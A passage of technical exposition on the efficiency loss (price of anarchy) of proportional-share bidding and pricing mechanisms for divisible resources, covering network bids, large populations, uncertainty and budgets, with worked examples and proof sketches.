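An example shows where this number comes from. Let the price be $bX$ up to a total of 1 and then rise almost vertically, so that the total is 1 both at the equilibrium and at the optimum. One user values a unit at 1 and a crowd values it at $b$. As with fixed supply, the crowd takes $b$ units, the top user takes $1 - b$, and the loss is $b(1 - b)$. But supplying one unit now costs $b/2$, so the optimal surplus is only $1 - b/2$, and

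$$\text{ratio} = 1 - \frac{b(1-b)}{1 - b/2}.$$

The same loss is therefore a larger fraction of a smaller surplus. At $b = 1/2$ the ratio is $2/3$ instead of $3/4$. A slightly richer crowd lowers the ratio slightly further, because the price and the cost are both higher. The ratio reaches its minimum at $b = 2 - \sqrt2$, about 0.586, where the top user has 41% of the total and the surplus is 0.464 out of a possible 0.707.

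The guarantee depends on the marginal cost starting at zero. This condition keeps the cost in this example at or below $b/2$, since a convex price that starts at zero and reaches $b$ can't lie above the straight line between those points. Suppose instead that every unit up to a total of 1 costs 0.9, and that the price then rises almost vertically. One user values a unit at 1 and a crowd values it at 0.9. The top user takes 0.1 and the crowd takes 0.9, but the crowd's units create no surplus. The total surplus is 0.01, compared with 0.1 at the optimum. As the unit cost and the crowd's value rise together toward 1, the ratio of the actual surplus to the optimal surplus goes to zero. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a link whose first unit of traffic already has a substantial cost.

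### A network with a bid for every link

When the resource is a network of links with fixed capacities, the simplest extension is to run the mechanism on each link separately. Each user makes a separate payment to each link it wants to use, receives a share of that link's capacity, and sends as much traffic as its shares allow.

Suppose a hundred links, each with a capacity of 1, form a chain. Each link has one local user who needs only that link and values a unit at 1. One through user needs the same amount on all hundred links and values a unit at 10. Giving the through user one unit adds 10 in value but takes a unit from each of the hundred local users, which loses 100. The optimal allocation therefore gives the through user nothing and has a surplus of 100.

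At the equilibrium, the through user gets $1/11$ of every link and each local user gets $10/11$, for a surplus of about 91.8. We can check this by splitting the through user's value of 10 evenly among the links, so a unit on each link is worth 0.1 to it. Each link is then a separate game between users with values of 1 and 0.1, who get shares of $10/11$ and $1/11$. The ratio of equilibrium surplus to maximum surplus is 0.918 on every link, and so in the whole network.

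Johari's proof for general networks works in the same way. At an equilibrium, he assigns each user a value per unit on each link, chosen so that the equilibrium payments on that link remain an equilibrium of the single-link game. Each link then yields at least $3/4$ of what it could contribute, so the network as a whole does too. The argument doesn't require the resources to be links, so the bound also holds for firms that bid for several raw materials, provided that each firm's profit is a concave, nondecreasing function of the materials it gets.

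The game may have no equilibrium when a link has more capacity than users need. Suppose every user needs two links in a row, with capacities of 1 and 2. The second link can never be full, yet the mechanism divides all of its capacity among those who pay. Some user must therefore be getting more than they can use, and would rather pay less. This rules out any equilibrium with a positive total payment for that link, but if the total is zero, nobody gets any capacity. Johari solves this by letting users also request an amount from each link, which they receive for free if nobody pays and the requests fit. An equilibrium then always exists, and every equilibrium satisfies the bound of $3/4$.

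### A network with one bid for a whole path

To bid on every link, each user has to know which links it uses and follow the price on each. Johari and Tsitsiklis regard this as a serious drawback in a large network. Kelly's original proposal avoids it by having each user make one payment for its whole path. The network sets a price for each link, and the user's payment buys traffic at the sum of the prices along the path. With price-taking users, this still reaches the optimum.

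With price-anticipating users, the guarantee disappears. Yang and Hajek (2007), in *VCG-Kelly Mechanisms for Allocation of Divisible Goods*, show this with a chain like the one above. Let $w_0$ be the through user's payment, $x_0$ its amount, and $W$ now the combined payment of all the local users. Each local user gets $1 - x_0$, so the price on its link is its payment divided by $1 - x_0$. The through user pays the sum of these prices, $W/(1 - x_0)$, on each of its $x_0$ units. Setting this equal to $w_0$ gives

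$$x_0 = \frac{w_0}{w_0 + W}.$$

Only the sum of the local payments matters. If the local user on the first link pays more, the through user's traffic falls on that link, and so it falls on all the others too. All hundred local users gain the same extra capacity, and ninety-nine of them pay nothing for it. Each local user takes only its own gain into account, so together they bid as if they were a single user with a value of 1, when the capacity is really worth 100 to them. Against a through user with a value of 10, they lose. The through user gets $10/11$ of every link and each local user gets $1/11$:

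| | A bid for every link | One bid per path |
|---|---:|---:|
| Through user's amount | 0.091 | 0.909 |
| Each local user's amount | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| Through user's total payment | 0.826 | 0.826 |
| All local users' payments | 8.264 | 0.083 |
| Surplus (optimum 100) | 91.8 | 18.2 |

The through user pays the same whether or not bids are separate. Without separate bids, the hundred local users together pay only as much as each of them pays with separate bids. When bids are separate, the through user's payment to each link stays on that link, so a local user cannot benefit from a payment on someone else's link.

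The loss is larger on longer chains. If the through user values a unit at $\gamma$ and there are $\gamma^2$ links, the ratio is $2/(1 + \gamma)$, which goes to zero as $\gamma$ grows. The example uses ordinary valuations and costs, and requires only many small users who each hold a different part of what one large user wants.

One bid per path can also leave the game without an equilibrium. In another example from Yang and Hajek, a through user crosses two links with capacities of 5 and 8, and each link has a local user. The through user and the local user on the larger link value a unit at 1, and the other local user values it at $1/8$. In the only candidate for an equilibrium, the through user and the local user on the larger link each pay 2 and get 4 units, while the other local user pays nothing and gets the 1 unit left on the smaller link. But if the local user on the larger link also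 paid nothing, the smaller link would limit the through user to 5 units, leaving 3 units of the larger link for free. That local user's payoff would rise from 2 to 3, so the candidate is not an equilibrium.

Whether the loss is bounded depends on how much users foresee. Johari shows that the equilibrium with separate bids gives every paying user the amount that Kelly's network would give it for the same total payment. In the chain, a network that received 0.826 from the through user and 0.083 from each local user would also give the through user $1/11$. The separate-bid equilibrium therefore also describes users who make one payment per path and foresee their effect on prices, but do not foresee that the network will move other users' money between links in response. The bound of $3/4$ still holds for such users, but the loss becomes unbounded once users foresee that response as well.

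## When does a larger population remove the loss, and when does it not?

When more users share a resource, each has less influence on the price. This removes the loss only if price-taking users would reach the optimum, as they do under proportional bidding and marginal-cost pricing. If the resource doesn't grow along with its users, each user also imposes costs on more people. Under average-cost pricing, a larger population tends to increase the loss, by an amount that depends on whether capacity grows too.

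Traffic researchers call the outcome with price-taking users a Wardrop equilibrium. *Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints* (2017) proves that, in games where users affect one another only through their average choice, Nash and Wardrop equilibria get closer together as the population grows. *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* (Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar result for traffic games in which each player's traffic shrinks to zero. Neither result shows that a large population is efficient, because the Wardrop equilibrium may be inefficient.

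### Bidding for a fixed supply

Under the proportional allocation mechanism, let $s$ be the largest user's share and $p$ the price. A user with a positive share stops bidding when $U_i'(x_i)(1 - x_i) = p$. The next unit is therefore worth at least $p$ to every such user, and it is worth most to the largest user, at $p/(1-s)$. As before, replacing each valuation with a straight line of the same slope can only lower the ratio. With a capacity of 1, the surplus is then at least $p$, and the optimum gives everything to the largest user, for a surplus of $p/(1-s)$. Hence

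$$\text{ratio} \;\ge\; \frac{p}{p/(1-s)} = 1 - s.$$

If no user has more than 1% of the capacity, users lose at most 1% of the surplus. A supplier can check this condition without knowing any valuations, because a user's share of the capacity equals its share of the payments.

Johari proves the matching limit theorem for users who join a link one after another. If there is a common limit on how much any of them values a first unit, and each user's share tends to zero, then the ratio tends to 1. The common limit is necessary. If every newcomer values a unit 2.41 times as much as the previous arrival, the price is too high for all but the two newest users, so only they hold a share. Each user's share eventually drops to zero, but the ratio stays at about 0.83.

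The number of users matters much less than the largest user's share of the capacity. In the worst case for this mechanism, where the ratio is $3/4$, one user who values a unit at 1 holds half the capacity, and a crowd of users who value it at $1/2$ hold the rest. Adding more users to the crowd would not change the ratio. But if a second user with a value of 1 joined, the whole loss would disappear, because the two would take half each, the price would still be $1/2$, and the crowd would get nothing.

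(Other bidding rules can do worse as the population grows. If the highest bidders simply split the resource equally, as in a first-price auction, the price of anarchy is $n/2$, according to *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms*.)

### Identical users who pay the marginal cost

For $n$ identical users who face a convex, differentiable price under marginal-cost pricing, Johari proves that the ratio is at least $2n/(2n+1)$. The proof extends the triangle argument for one user. Let each unit be worth $a$ to everyone. Each user takes $X/n$ and stops when

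$$a = p + \frac{X}{n}\,p',$$

so the price has a slope of $n(a-p)/X$ at the equilibrium. A convex price keeps rising at least this fast, and reaches $a$ within another $X/n$ units. The missing surplus therefore fits inside a triangle with base $X/n$ and height $a-p$, and is at most $(a-p)X/(2n)$. The users already have a combined payoff of $(a-p)X$, so

$$\text{ratio} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1 + 1/(2n)} = \frac{2n}{2n+1}.$$

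The ratio of equilibrium surplus to maximum surplus is 0.8 for two users, 0.952 for ten and 0.995 for a hundred. With more users, each has less reason to hold back, so the price must rise more steeply for them to stop at the same point. A steeper rise leaves less surplus to gain beyond that point.

Johari doubted that the theorem would extend to networks, because users with different routes are not really identical. Harks and Miller prove that it does extend if all users have the same routes available. They also prove a tight guarantee of $3/4$ for any number of identical users when costs are polynomials of any degree with non-negative coefficients. The $3/4$ comes from the case of a single user with a straight-line marginal cost. A supplier who knows there are at least two users can rely on the better bound of $2n/(2n+1)$.

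When users differ, small shares do not always remove the loss. For smooth convex prices, the worst-case price of anarchy with $n$ users grows like $\sqrt n/2$, even though every share shrinks to zero in the games that produce this growth. With ten thousand users in such a game, the largest share is 1%, yet the users and supplier together keep less than 2% of the optimal surplus. The price gets steeper as the population grows, so a user's influence, $x_i\,p'(X)$, can stay large while the user's share shrinks.

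If the marginal cost is a fixed straight line, the earlier formula gives a ratio of at least $1/(1+s)^2$, which is 98% when the largest share $s$ is 1%. Proportional bidding with a fixed supply needs no such condition on the cost.

### Identical users who take unequal amounts

The bound of $2n/(2n+1)$ relies on identical users taking equal amounts, which they may not do if the price has a corner. In an example from Johari's thesis, the resource is free until the total amount $X$ reaches 1, and the price is $X - 1$ after that. With ten users, each values the resource at 0.01 per unit up to an amount of 0.101 and has no use for more.

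| | Optimum | Equal equilibrium | Unequal equilibrium |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First user's amount | 0.101 | 0.100 | 0.910 |
| Each other user's amount | 0.101 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| Total | 1.010 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Surplus | 0.01005 | 0.01000 | 0.00191 |

In the unequal equilibrium, the first user holds nine times as much as it can use. It gains nothing by giving any back, because the price is zero. Each of the others would like more, but any increase takes the total past 1, where the price starts to rise. An extra unit would raise the price of what the user already has, costing it $0.01 \times 1$, which is exactly what the unit is worth to it.

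The ratio is 0.19 with ten users. In the general version, each of $n$ users values a unit at $1/n^2$ up to an amount of $(1 + 1/n^2)/n$, and the ratio falls roughly as $2/n$, to about 0.02 with a hundred users. The first user's share approaches 1 as $n$ grows, so a larger population doesn't make every user small here. With the same users and price, the equal equilibrium keeps more than 99% of the surplus, so the loss depends on which equilibrium the users reach.

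The valuations in this example also have a corner, but Johari notes that a smooth version would work too. The example depends on the valuations leveling off. If identical users had straight-line valuations, it would not matter who held the units, and Johari shows that the bound of $2n/(2n+1)$ then holds even when the price has a corner.

### Average-cost pricing with and without new capacity

Suppose $n$ users each have the valuation $U(x) = x - x^2/2$ for amounts up to 1, beyond which more adds no value. The cost is $C(X) = X^2$, so under average-cost pricing the price is $X$. Each user stops when $1 - x = X + x$. With $X = nx$, this gives $x = 1/(n+2)$, compared with $1/(2n+1)$ at the optimum. The surplus is $3n/\big(2(n+2)^2\big)$ at the equilibrium and $n/\big(2(2n+1)\big)$ at the optimum, so

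$$\text{ratio} = \frac{3(2n+1)}{(n+2)^2}.$$

The ratio of equilibrium surplus to optimal surplus tends to zero as the number of users $n$ grows. The optimal surplus levels off at $1/4$ because the resource is limited, while the equilibrium surplus shrinks roughly as $3/(2n)$.

Now let the supplier add capacity in proportion to the number of users, so that the cost is $X^2/n$ and the price is $X/n$. The price is then just the average amount per user. Each user stops when

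$$1 - x = x + \frac{x}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{n}{2n+1}.$$

The surplus per user is $x - \tfrac32 x^2$, which is largest at $x = 1/3$, where it equals $1/6$. Therefore

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{3n^2 + 6n}{(2n+1)^2}.$$

| Users | Amount each, fixed capacity | Ratio, fixed capacity | Amount each, growing capacity | Ratio, growing capacity |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.333 | 1.000 | 0.333 | 1.000 |
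| 2 | 0.250 | 0.938 | 0.400 | 0.960 |
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.438 | 0.476 | 0.816 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.058 | 0.498 | 0.757 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.500 | 0.751 |

When capacity grows with the population, the ratio tends to $3/4$, the same as for price-taking users. Price-taking users would each take half a unit, where $1 - x = x$, for a surplus of $1/8$ per user instead of the optimal $1/6$. New capacity keeps the crowding from getting worse, but it doesn't make users pay for the crowding they cause. If the supplier charged the marginal cost of $2X/n$ instead, the ratio would be $1 - 4/(3n+2)^2$, which is 0.84 with one user and 0.996 with ten.

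How much growing capacity helps depends on how quickly the users' valuations level off. For the valuation $x - b x^2/2$, the same calculation gives a limit of

$$1 - \frac{1}{(1+b)^2}.$$

The limit is about 0.94 at $b = 3$ and about 0.17 at $b = 0.1$. Users who soon have enough leave some of the new capacity unused, so the average cost stays well below what the first units are worth to them. That gap mostly disappears when users always want more, because they keep filling the new capacity.

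At $b = 0$ the valuations are linear and the limit is zero. With $U(x) = x$ and a price of $X/n$, each user takes $n/(n+1)$ and the ratio is $4n/(n+1)^2$, the same as with fixed capacity. Capacity doesn't affect the ratio for any linear valuations, because making the resource $k$ times as large is equivalent to measuring it in units $k$ times as big, which multiplies all amounts and payoffs by $k$. The worst-case guarantee of $4/(n+3)$ under average-cost pricing therefore doesn't improve when capacity grows with the population.

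### When users can't change how much they take in total

A large population can be efficient under average-cost pricing if each user has to take a set total and chooses only when or where to take it. Paccagnan, Parise and Lygeros (2018), in *On the Efficiency of Nash Equilibria in Aggregative Charging Games*, study users who choose when to charge their electric cars. The price in each period depends on average demand in that period. This is average-cost pricing because the cost to be minimised is the total electricity bill, which is the sum of all payments.

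Paccagnan and colleagues prove that the loss vanishes as the number of cars grows if the price in every period is $\alpha z^k$, where $z$ is the average demand and $\alpha$ and $k$ are positive constants. This happens because the cost in a period is $\alpha z^{k+1}$, so its marginal cost is always $k+1$ times the price. The cheapest period, to which cars move their charging, is therefore also the period with the lowest marginal cost. The factor of $k+1$ would matter if drivers could decide to charge less, because they would compare the price with what the electricity is worth to them. That comparison caused the loss in the previous example, where the price was proportional to average use (the case $k=1$).

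For any price function other than $\alpha z^k$ that satisfies their assumptions and stays the same in every period, Paccagnan and colleagues construct a sequence of increasingly large populations in which some of the loss remains. Adding a fixed charge to $\alpha z^k$ is enough to make the price no longer proportional to marginal cost.

Road traffic gives a similar result for a different kind of growth, in which total demand rises while the roads stay the same. *A convergence analysis of the price of anarchy in atomic congestion games* (2020) describes work by Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues on drivers who each have a negligible effect on traffic. If delays are polynomials and each route's share of demand stays roughly constant, the ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost tends to 1. When all the polynomials have the same degree, this happens because the highest power dominates every delay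 in heavy traffic.

The traffic model differs from the fixed-capacity example above, where more demand on the same resource destroyed nearly all the surplus, because its drivers have to travel. The total amount of travel therefore can't be too high, and only the choice of roads can be inefficient. The roads still become badly congested, but a planner who had to move the same number of people could do little better.

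### What general theorems on large games require

Feldman, Immorlica and colleagues (2015), in *The Price of Anarchy in Large Games*, give a general method for finding the loss in the limit without solving for the equilibrium. In its simplest form, the method requires that each user has an alternative strategy, which may not depend on what the others are currently doing. Suppose users consider switching to these strategies one at a time. The payoffs they would get must add up to at least

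$$(1 - \varepsilon)\,S^* - R,$$

where $S^*$ is the optimal surplus, $R$ is the supplier's revenue, and $\varepsilon$ tends to zero as the population grows. At a Nash equilibrium nobody gains by switching, so the users' actual payoffs add up to at least this much. Adding the revenue back shows that the surplus is at least $(1-\varepsilon)S^*$. (This assumes that supply itself costs nothing.)

To verify the condition, Feldman and colleagues replace each user's payoff with the payoff it would expect if it ignored its own effect on prices. The replacement payoffs must satisfy the inequality and approach the true payoffs as the population grows. The optimal surplus must also grow at least in proportion to the number of users. Otherwise, the small gaps between replacement and true payoffs, summed over all $n$ users, could be a large part of that surplus. A single link of fixed capacity fails this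 growth requirement, so the largest-share bound is useful there.

Having many users does not by itself make the imagined payoffs accurate. Feldman and colleagues illustrate this with an auction from Swinkels, in which $n$ bidders compete for $n$ units and each wants up to two. Each bidder's values for the two units are random draws between 2 and 3, and the higher draw is the value of the first unit. The highest $n$ bids win, and every unit sells at the highest losing bid.

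In one equilibrium, everyone bids truthfully for a first unit and zero for a second, so each bidder gets one unit for free. To win a second unit, a bidder would have to outbid someone whose bid is at least 2, and that bid would then set the price of both units. The bidder would pay at least 4 to gain a unit worth at most 3. The average surplus per bidder is about 2.67, compared with 2.75 at the optimum. This 3% loss remains however many bidders there are, because supply and demand match exactly and one bidder can still move the price from 0 to 2.

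As the number of bidders $n$ grows, the loss shrinks to zero if each bidder has a small fixed chance of not turning up. Nobody then knows which bid will set the price, so a single extra bid barely changes the expected price. Feldman and colleagues prove that the loss shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$, even when the supplier sells several types of goods in separate auctions and bidders value them in combination. Random supply doesn't always remove the loss in that setting, because bidders may not know which good will be plentiful and some bid on the wrong one.

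*Large Market Games with Near Optimal Efficiency* (Cole and Tao, 2015) extends this line of work to divisible goods without needing randomness. Buyers have fixed budgets, have no other use for the money, and choose how to report their preferences. If there are $m$ goods and $L$ is the total budget divided by the largest single budget, the price of anarchy is at most $e^{m/L}$. With two goods and no buyer holding more than 1% of the money, the buyers keep at least 98% of the benchmark, which is the market outcome under truthful reports. The result resembles the largest-share bound, except that this benchmark need not maximise total value.

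Cole and Tao assume that a higher price for one good never reduces demand for another. If buyers need goods in fixed proportions, this assumption fails, and the price of anarchy can be as high as $m$ even when every buyer is small.

In road traffic, some loss usually remains even when the population is large. When each of $n$ drivers controls $1/n$ of the traffic and the delay on each road is a linear function of its traffic, Feldman and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy converges to at most $4/3$, the known bound for infinitely small drivers. For a finite number of drivers who can't split their traffic, the worst case is $5/2$. But *Rare Nash Equilibria and the Price of Anarchy in Large Static Games* (2017) shows that if the roads are fixed and each driver's type is drawn independently at random, the probability of a price of anarchy noticeably above $4/3$ falls faster than exponentially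 in the number of drivers.

A loss can also persist for reasons unrelated to influence on prices. *Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) studies a platform that divides a fixed budget among contributors without knowing their costs. If it pays contributors in proportion to what they add, and each one's cost is a tiny part of the budget, the platform gets at least about half of the best possible value. Suppose one group of contributors has no costs and is worth 100 in total, while a second group is also worth 100 but needs the whole budget to cover its costs. Once the first group has joined, anyone in the second would be paid slightly less than their costs, so they stay out and the platform gets 100 instead of 200. The paper proves that no deterministic payment rule that ignores costs can guarantee more than half, however small the contributors are.

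## What changes when users are uncertain, randomise or have fixed budgets?

The guarantee of three quarters for proportional bidding assumes that users know each other's valuations, that each settles on one bid, and that none has a limit on what it can pay. If users know only how likely various valuations are, or learn to bid from experience, the best proven guarantee for a single resource drops to one half. When users need several resources together, uncertainty can destroy almost all of the surplus. When users have fixed budgets, surplus is no longer a sensible measure of what a mechanism can achieve.

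### Wider kinds of equilibrium

The equilibria in the earlier sections were pure, meaning each user chooses a single bid. In a mixed equilibrium, each user draws its bid at random, independently of the others, and no user can raise its expected payoff by bidding differently.

A coarse-correlated equilibrium also allows users' bids to move together, as they might if everyone reacts to the same history. It requires only that no user would do better on average by committing in advance to one fixed bid. A user who plays the same game many times has "no regret" if their average payoff is about as high as the best single bid would have earned against the same opposing bids. If all users learn to bid with no regret, the overall record of their bids approaches a coarse-correlated equilibrium.

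In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, each user knows its own valuation but only the probability distributions of the others' valuations. It chooses a bid for each valuation it might have, and each bid must be the best on average. The results below assume that users' valuations are independent.

Every pure equilibrium is also a mixed equilibrium and a coarse correlated equilibrium, and a game with known valuations is a special case of a game with uncertain ones. Allowing randomisation or uncertainty can therefore weaken a worst-case guarantee but cannot improve it.

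Randomising independently makes no difference when there is one resource. *Welfare guarantees for proportional allocations* proves that every mixed equilibrium is then pure, even when valuations or budgets are uncertain. Each extra unit of money buys less of the resource than the one before, so a user's expected payoff is strictly concave in its bid and only one bid can be best.

Uncertainty changes how users bid. Suppose user 1 values a unit at 1, while user 2 values it at $1/2$ with probability $1/2$ and at 0 otherwise. If user 1 knew that user 2 was interested, the bids would be $2/9$ and $1/9$, and user 1 would get two thirds of the resource. If user 1 doesn't know, it bids only $1/8$, because half of the time it has no rival and any positive bid would win everything. User 2 also bids $1/8$ when it is interested, and the two split the resource equally. The expected surplus falls from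 $11/12$ to $7/8$ of the maximum.

User 1 now sometimes gets half the resource and sometimes gets all of it. This breaks the proof of the $3/4$ bound, which replaces each valuation with its tangent at the user's equilibrium amount. When that amount is random, a curved valuation has no single point at which to draw the tangent.

### Smoothness

Syrgkanis and Tardos (2012), in *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms*, get around this with a method that doesn't require knowing what the equilibrium looks like. They call a mechanism $(\lambda, \mu)$-smooth if, for any valuations and any bids, each user has an alternative bid such that

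$$\sum_i \big(\text{payoff of user } i \text{ if it alone switches}\big) \;\ge\; \lambda S^* - \mu W,$$

where $S^*$ is the optimal surplus and $W$ is the sum of the current payments. The condition for large games in the previous section had the same form, with a $\lambda$ that tended to 1.

By the same reasoning, the surplus at an equilibrium is at least $\lambda S^* + (1-\mu)W$, so users keep at least a fraction $\lambda$ of the optimum if $\mu$ is at most 1.

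Since the inequality holds for every possible set of bids, it also holds on average over random ones, however they are correlated. The alternative bid must not depend on what the others are currently bidding, so that a user could commit to it in advance. (Syrgkanis and Tardos let it depend on the user's own current bid, which some auctions need, but then the result covers a narrower class of correlated equilibria.)

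Here is their alternative bid for the proportional allocation mechanism, with a capacity of 1. Let $x_i^*$ be user $i$'s share at the optimum, $v_i^*$ its value for that share, and $B$ the sum of the other users' bids. User $i$ draws a bid uniformly between 0 and $h v_i^*$, hoping to get at least a fraction $f$ of its optimal share. We choose $h$ and $f$ later.

1. To get $f x_i^*$, the user needs to bid $f x_i^* B/(1 - f x_i^*)$, which is at most $f x_i^* B/(1-f)$.
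2. By concavity, this amount is worth at least $f v_i^*$.
3. The random bid falls short of what is needed with a probability of at most $f x_i^* B/\big((1-f)\,h v_i^*\big)$.
4. The average payment is $h v_i^*/2$.

The expected payoff is therefore at least

$$\left(f - \frac h2\right) v_i^* - \frac{f^2}{h(1-f)}\,x_i^* B.$$

Now add this up over all users. The values $v_i^*$ add up to $S^*$, the shares $x_i^*$ add up to 1, and $B$ is never more than $W$. Choosing $h = f^2/(1-f)$ makes $\mu$ equal to 1. The best choice of $f$ is then about 0.42, with $h$ about 0.31, and it gives

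$$\lambda = 2 - \sqrt3 \approx 0.268.$$

A user who doesn't know the others' valuations can't work out its optimal share, which depends on them. Syrgkanis and Tardos solve this by having the user sample valuations for the others from the known distributions and bid as if they were real. The sampled valuations have the same distribution as the real ones, so the inequality still holds on average and the guarantee also applies to Bayes-Nash equilibria.

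The same 27% holds when users bid on several resources at once, provided that having more of one resource never makes another more valuable.

### From a quarter to a half

*Welfare guarantees for proportional allocations* raises the guarantee to $1/2$ for both coarse-correlated and Bayes-Nash equilibria, using a simpler alternative bid. Suppose first that the others' total bid $B$ is certain. If user $i$ bids $x_i^* B$, its share is

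$$\frac{x_i^*}{1 + x_i^*} \ge \frac{x_i^*}{2},$$

which is worth at least $v_i^*/2$. Summing the payoffs gives at least $S^*/2 - W$, so $\lambda = 1/2$ and $\mu = 1$.

If $B$ is random, the user bids $x_i^*$ times the average of $B$. The user sometimes gets more than $x_i^*$, but the excess may be worth nothing if their valuation has levelled off. Let $q$ be the probability that the user gets $x_i^*$ or less. The paper shows that the user's expected value is at least $v_i^*(1 - q + q^2/2)$, which is never below $v_i^*/2$.

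An inequality of this kind cannot give a better guarantee. In the worst game for pure equilibria, one user values a unit at 1 and a large crowd values it at $1/2$. At equilibrium, the top user's payoff is $1/4$, the crowd's combined payoff is close to zero, and the crowd's bids add up to $1/4$. Since the top user gets everything at the optimum, only the crowd's bids count on the right-hand side. The inequality reduces to $1/4 \ge \lambda - \mu/4$, which limits the guarantee to $1/2$, although the equilibrium achieves $3/4$ of the optimal surplus. A better bound would have to use more information about how users behave at equilibrium.

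The paper leaves open whether the true figure is $1/2$, $3/4$ or something in between. For known valuations, it reports no coarse-correlated equilibrium that isn't also pure. But the $3/4$ bound fails if valuations are uncertain and users' bids can depend on one another's valuations. In the paper's example, user 1 values a unit at 1 with probability 0.67, and user 2 values it at 0.29 with probability 0.76. Each otherwise values it at almost nothing. When both are interested, user 1 bids 0.107 and user 2 bids 0.151, so user 2 gets 59% of the resource despite valuing it less. When only one is interested, that user gets nearly all of it and pays almost nothing. User 1 would gain by bidding more when both are interested. But a coarse-correlated equilibrium only rules out gains from switching to a fixed bid, which user 1 would also have to pay when user 2 isn't interested. The ratio is about 0.715,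 and the proof of $1/2$ doesn't cover equilibria of this type.

### Several resources

A valuation is subadditive if two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values. For such valuations, *On the Efficiency of the Proportional Allocation Mechanism for Divisible Resources* proves that users keep at least half of the surplus at any coarse-correlated or Bayes-Nash equilibrium, for any number of resources.

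The proof uses another alternative bid. Let $B_j$ be the others' total bid on resource $j$, which is random. User $i$ draws a second, independent sample $B_j'$ from the same distribution, and bids $x_{ij}^* B_j'$ on each resource. Its share of resource $j$ is then

$$\frac{x_{ij}^* B_j'}{x_{ij}^* B_j' + B_j}.$$

The two samples are equally likely to come out the other way round, which would give the user $x_{ij}^* B_j/(x_{ij}^* B_j + B_j')$. Both denominators are at most $B_j + B_j'$, so the two shares add up to at least $x_{ij}^*$. By subadditivity, the values of the two bundles add up to at least the value of the optimal bundle. The user's expected value is therefore at least half of $v_i^*$, and the rest of the argument is as before.

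This bound is tight. The paper's example has two users and many resources. User 2 gets a value of $V$ from any amount of any resource, and $2V$ if it gets at least half of every resource. User 1 has much less to gain and needs only half of any one resource. It bids on only one, chosen at random. User 2 would have to bid on all of them to be sure of getting half of each, which is so expensive that it usually bids nothing and gives up the second $V$. As the number of resources grows, the ratio falls to $1/2$. The paper proves the same limit for every mechanism whose outcome stays the same when all bids are multiplied by a constant, as long as each user's payment depends only on its own bids.

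The same paper proves that Bayes-Nash equilibria can be arbitrarily inefficient when valuations are concave. Suppose there are 100 resources. User 1 needs all of them in equal amounts, so its value is the smallest of its 100 shares. User 2 wants only one resource and values a unit of it at 0.1. User 1 knows this but doesn't know which resource user 2 wants, and all 100 are equally likely. The optimum gives everything to user 1, for a surplus of 1.

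| | User 1 | User 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bid on the contested resource | 0.0008 | 0.0083 |
| Bid on each other resource | 0.0008 | 0 |
| Total payment | 0.0826 | 0.0083 |
| Share of the contested resource | 0.091 | 0.909 |
| Value | 0.091 | 0.091 |

The surplus is only 0.18. User 1 already gets the other 99 resources in full, and any positive bid would have been enough for that. To get more of the contested resource, it would have to raise all 100 bids, so adding a cent to its bid there costs it a dollar in total. With $m$ resources and a value of $1/\sqrt m$ per unit for user 2, the ratio is $2/(\sqrt m + 1)$, which goes to zero as $m$ grows.

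This doesn't contradict the guarantee of one half, because user 1's valuation is concave but not subadditive. User 1 gets no value from any 99 of the resources, or from the remaining one alone, but values all 100 together at 1. This can't happen with a single resource, because every concave valuation that starts at zero is then subadditive.

The bad outcome also requires uncertainty. If user 1 knew which resource was contested, it could spend its money there, get $10/11$ of it, and bring the surplus to about 0.92. Johari's bound of $3/4$ for separate bids on every link covers users who need several links together, but only if they know how much competition they face on each link.

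### When unspent money is worthless

Some users have a fixed budget that is worthless to them unless they spend it, such as researchers with credits for a shared computer. *On the Efficiency of the Proportional Allocation Mechanism for Divisible Resources* mentions two 2005 studies, one by Zhang and one by Feldman, Lai and Zhang, of proportional bidding with budgets and payoffs that are not simply value minus payment. An example shows that the loss can grow with the square root of the number of users when unspent money is worthless.

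Suppose each of $n$ users has a budget of 1, spends all of it, and chooses only how to divide it among the resources. Money no longer provides a common scale for comparing users, so we measure each user's value as a fraction of what the whole supply would be worth to that user.

Suppose 100 users, each with a budget of 1, share ten resources. Ten specialists each want only one resource, a different one for each, and the other 90 users value all the resources equally. These 90 spread their budgets evenly, so they bid a total of 9 on each resource. The specialist bids 1 and gets a tenth of it. The specialists' values add up to 1 and the other users' to 0.9, for a total of 1.9. Giving each specialist its whole resource would yield 10, so the ratio is 0.19. With $n$ users and $\sqrt n$ resources, the ratio is about $2/\sqrt n$.

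For concave valuations, the loss can't grow faster than this. Let $V$ be the total value at a pure equilibrium and $S^*$ the total at the optimum. Two options are always open to a user:

- It can divide its budget in the same proportions as the others' combined spending. It then gets $1/n$ of every resource, which is worth at least $1/n$ to it, so $V \ge 1$.
- It can aim for its optimal bundle. If the others' spending on the resources, weighted by the user's optimal shares, is $P_i$, the user can get at least $1/(1+P_i)$ of that bundle. The $P_i$ add up to at most $n$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives $V \ge S^{*2}/(S^* + n)$.

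The ratio $V/S^*$ is therefore at least $1/S^*$ and at least $S^*/(S^*+n)$. As $S^*$ grows, the first limit falls and the second rises. They meet when $S^*$ is close to $\sqrt n$, so the ratio is always at least

$$\frac{2}{1 + \sqrt{1 + 4n}},$$

or roughly $1/\sqrt n$. For a hundred users this is 0.095.

### Liquid welfare

More often, users do value the money they keep but can't pay more than they have. Suppose user 1 values a unit of a single resource at 100 but has a budget of only 0.01, while user 2 values it at 1 and has plenty of money. User 1 bids its whole budget, user 2 bids 0.09, and user 1 gets a tenth of the resource. The surplus is 10.9 out of a possible 100. This fraction can be even smaller if user 1 is poorer and values the resource more. A mechanism whose only information about users is what they pay can hardly do better.

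Liquid welfare, which Syrgkanis and Tardos call "effective welfare", takes this into account. It caps each user's value at its budget $c_i$:

$$\sum_i \min\{U_i(x_i),\, c_i\}.$$

In the example, the equilibrium achieves 0.91 of a possible 1.01, or 90%. The drawback of this measure is that a poor user counts for very little, however much that user would benefit.

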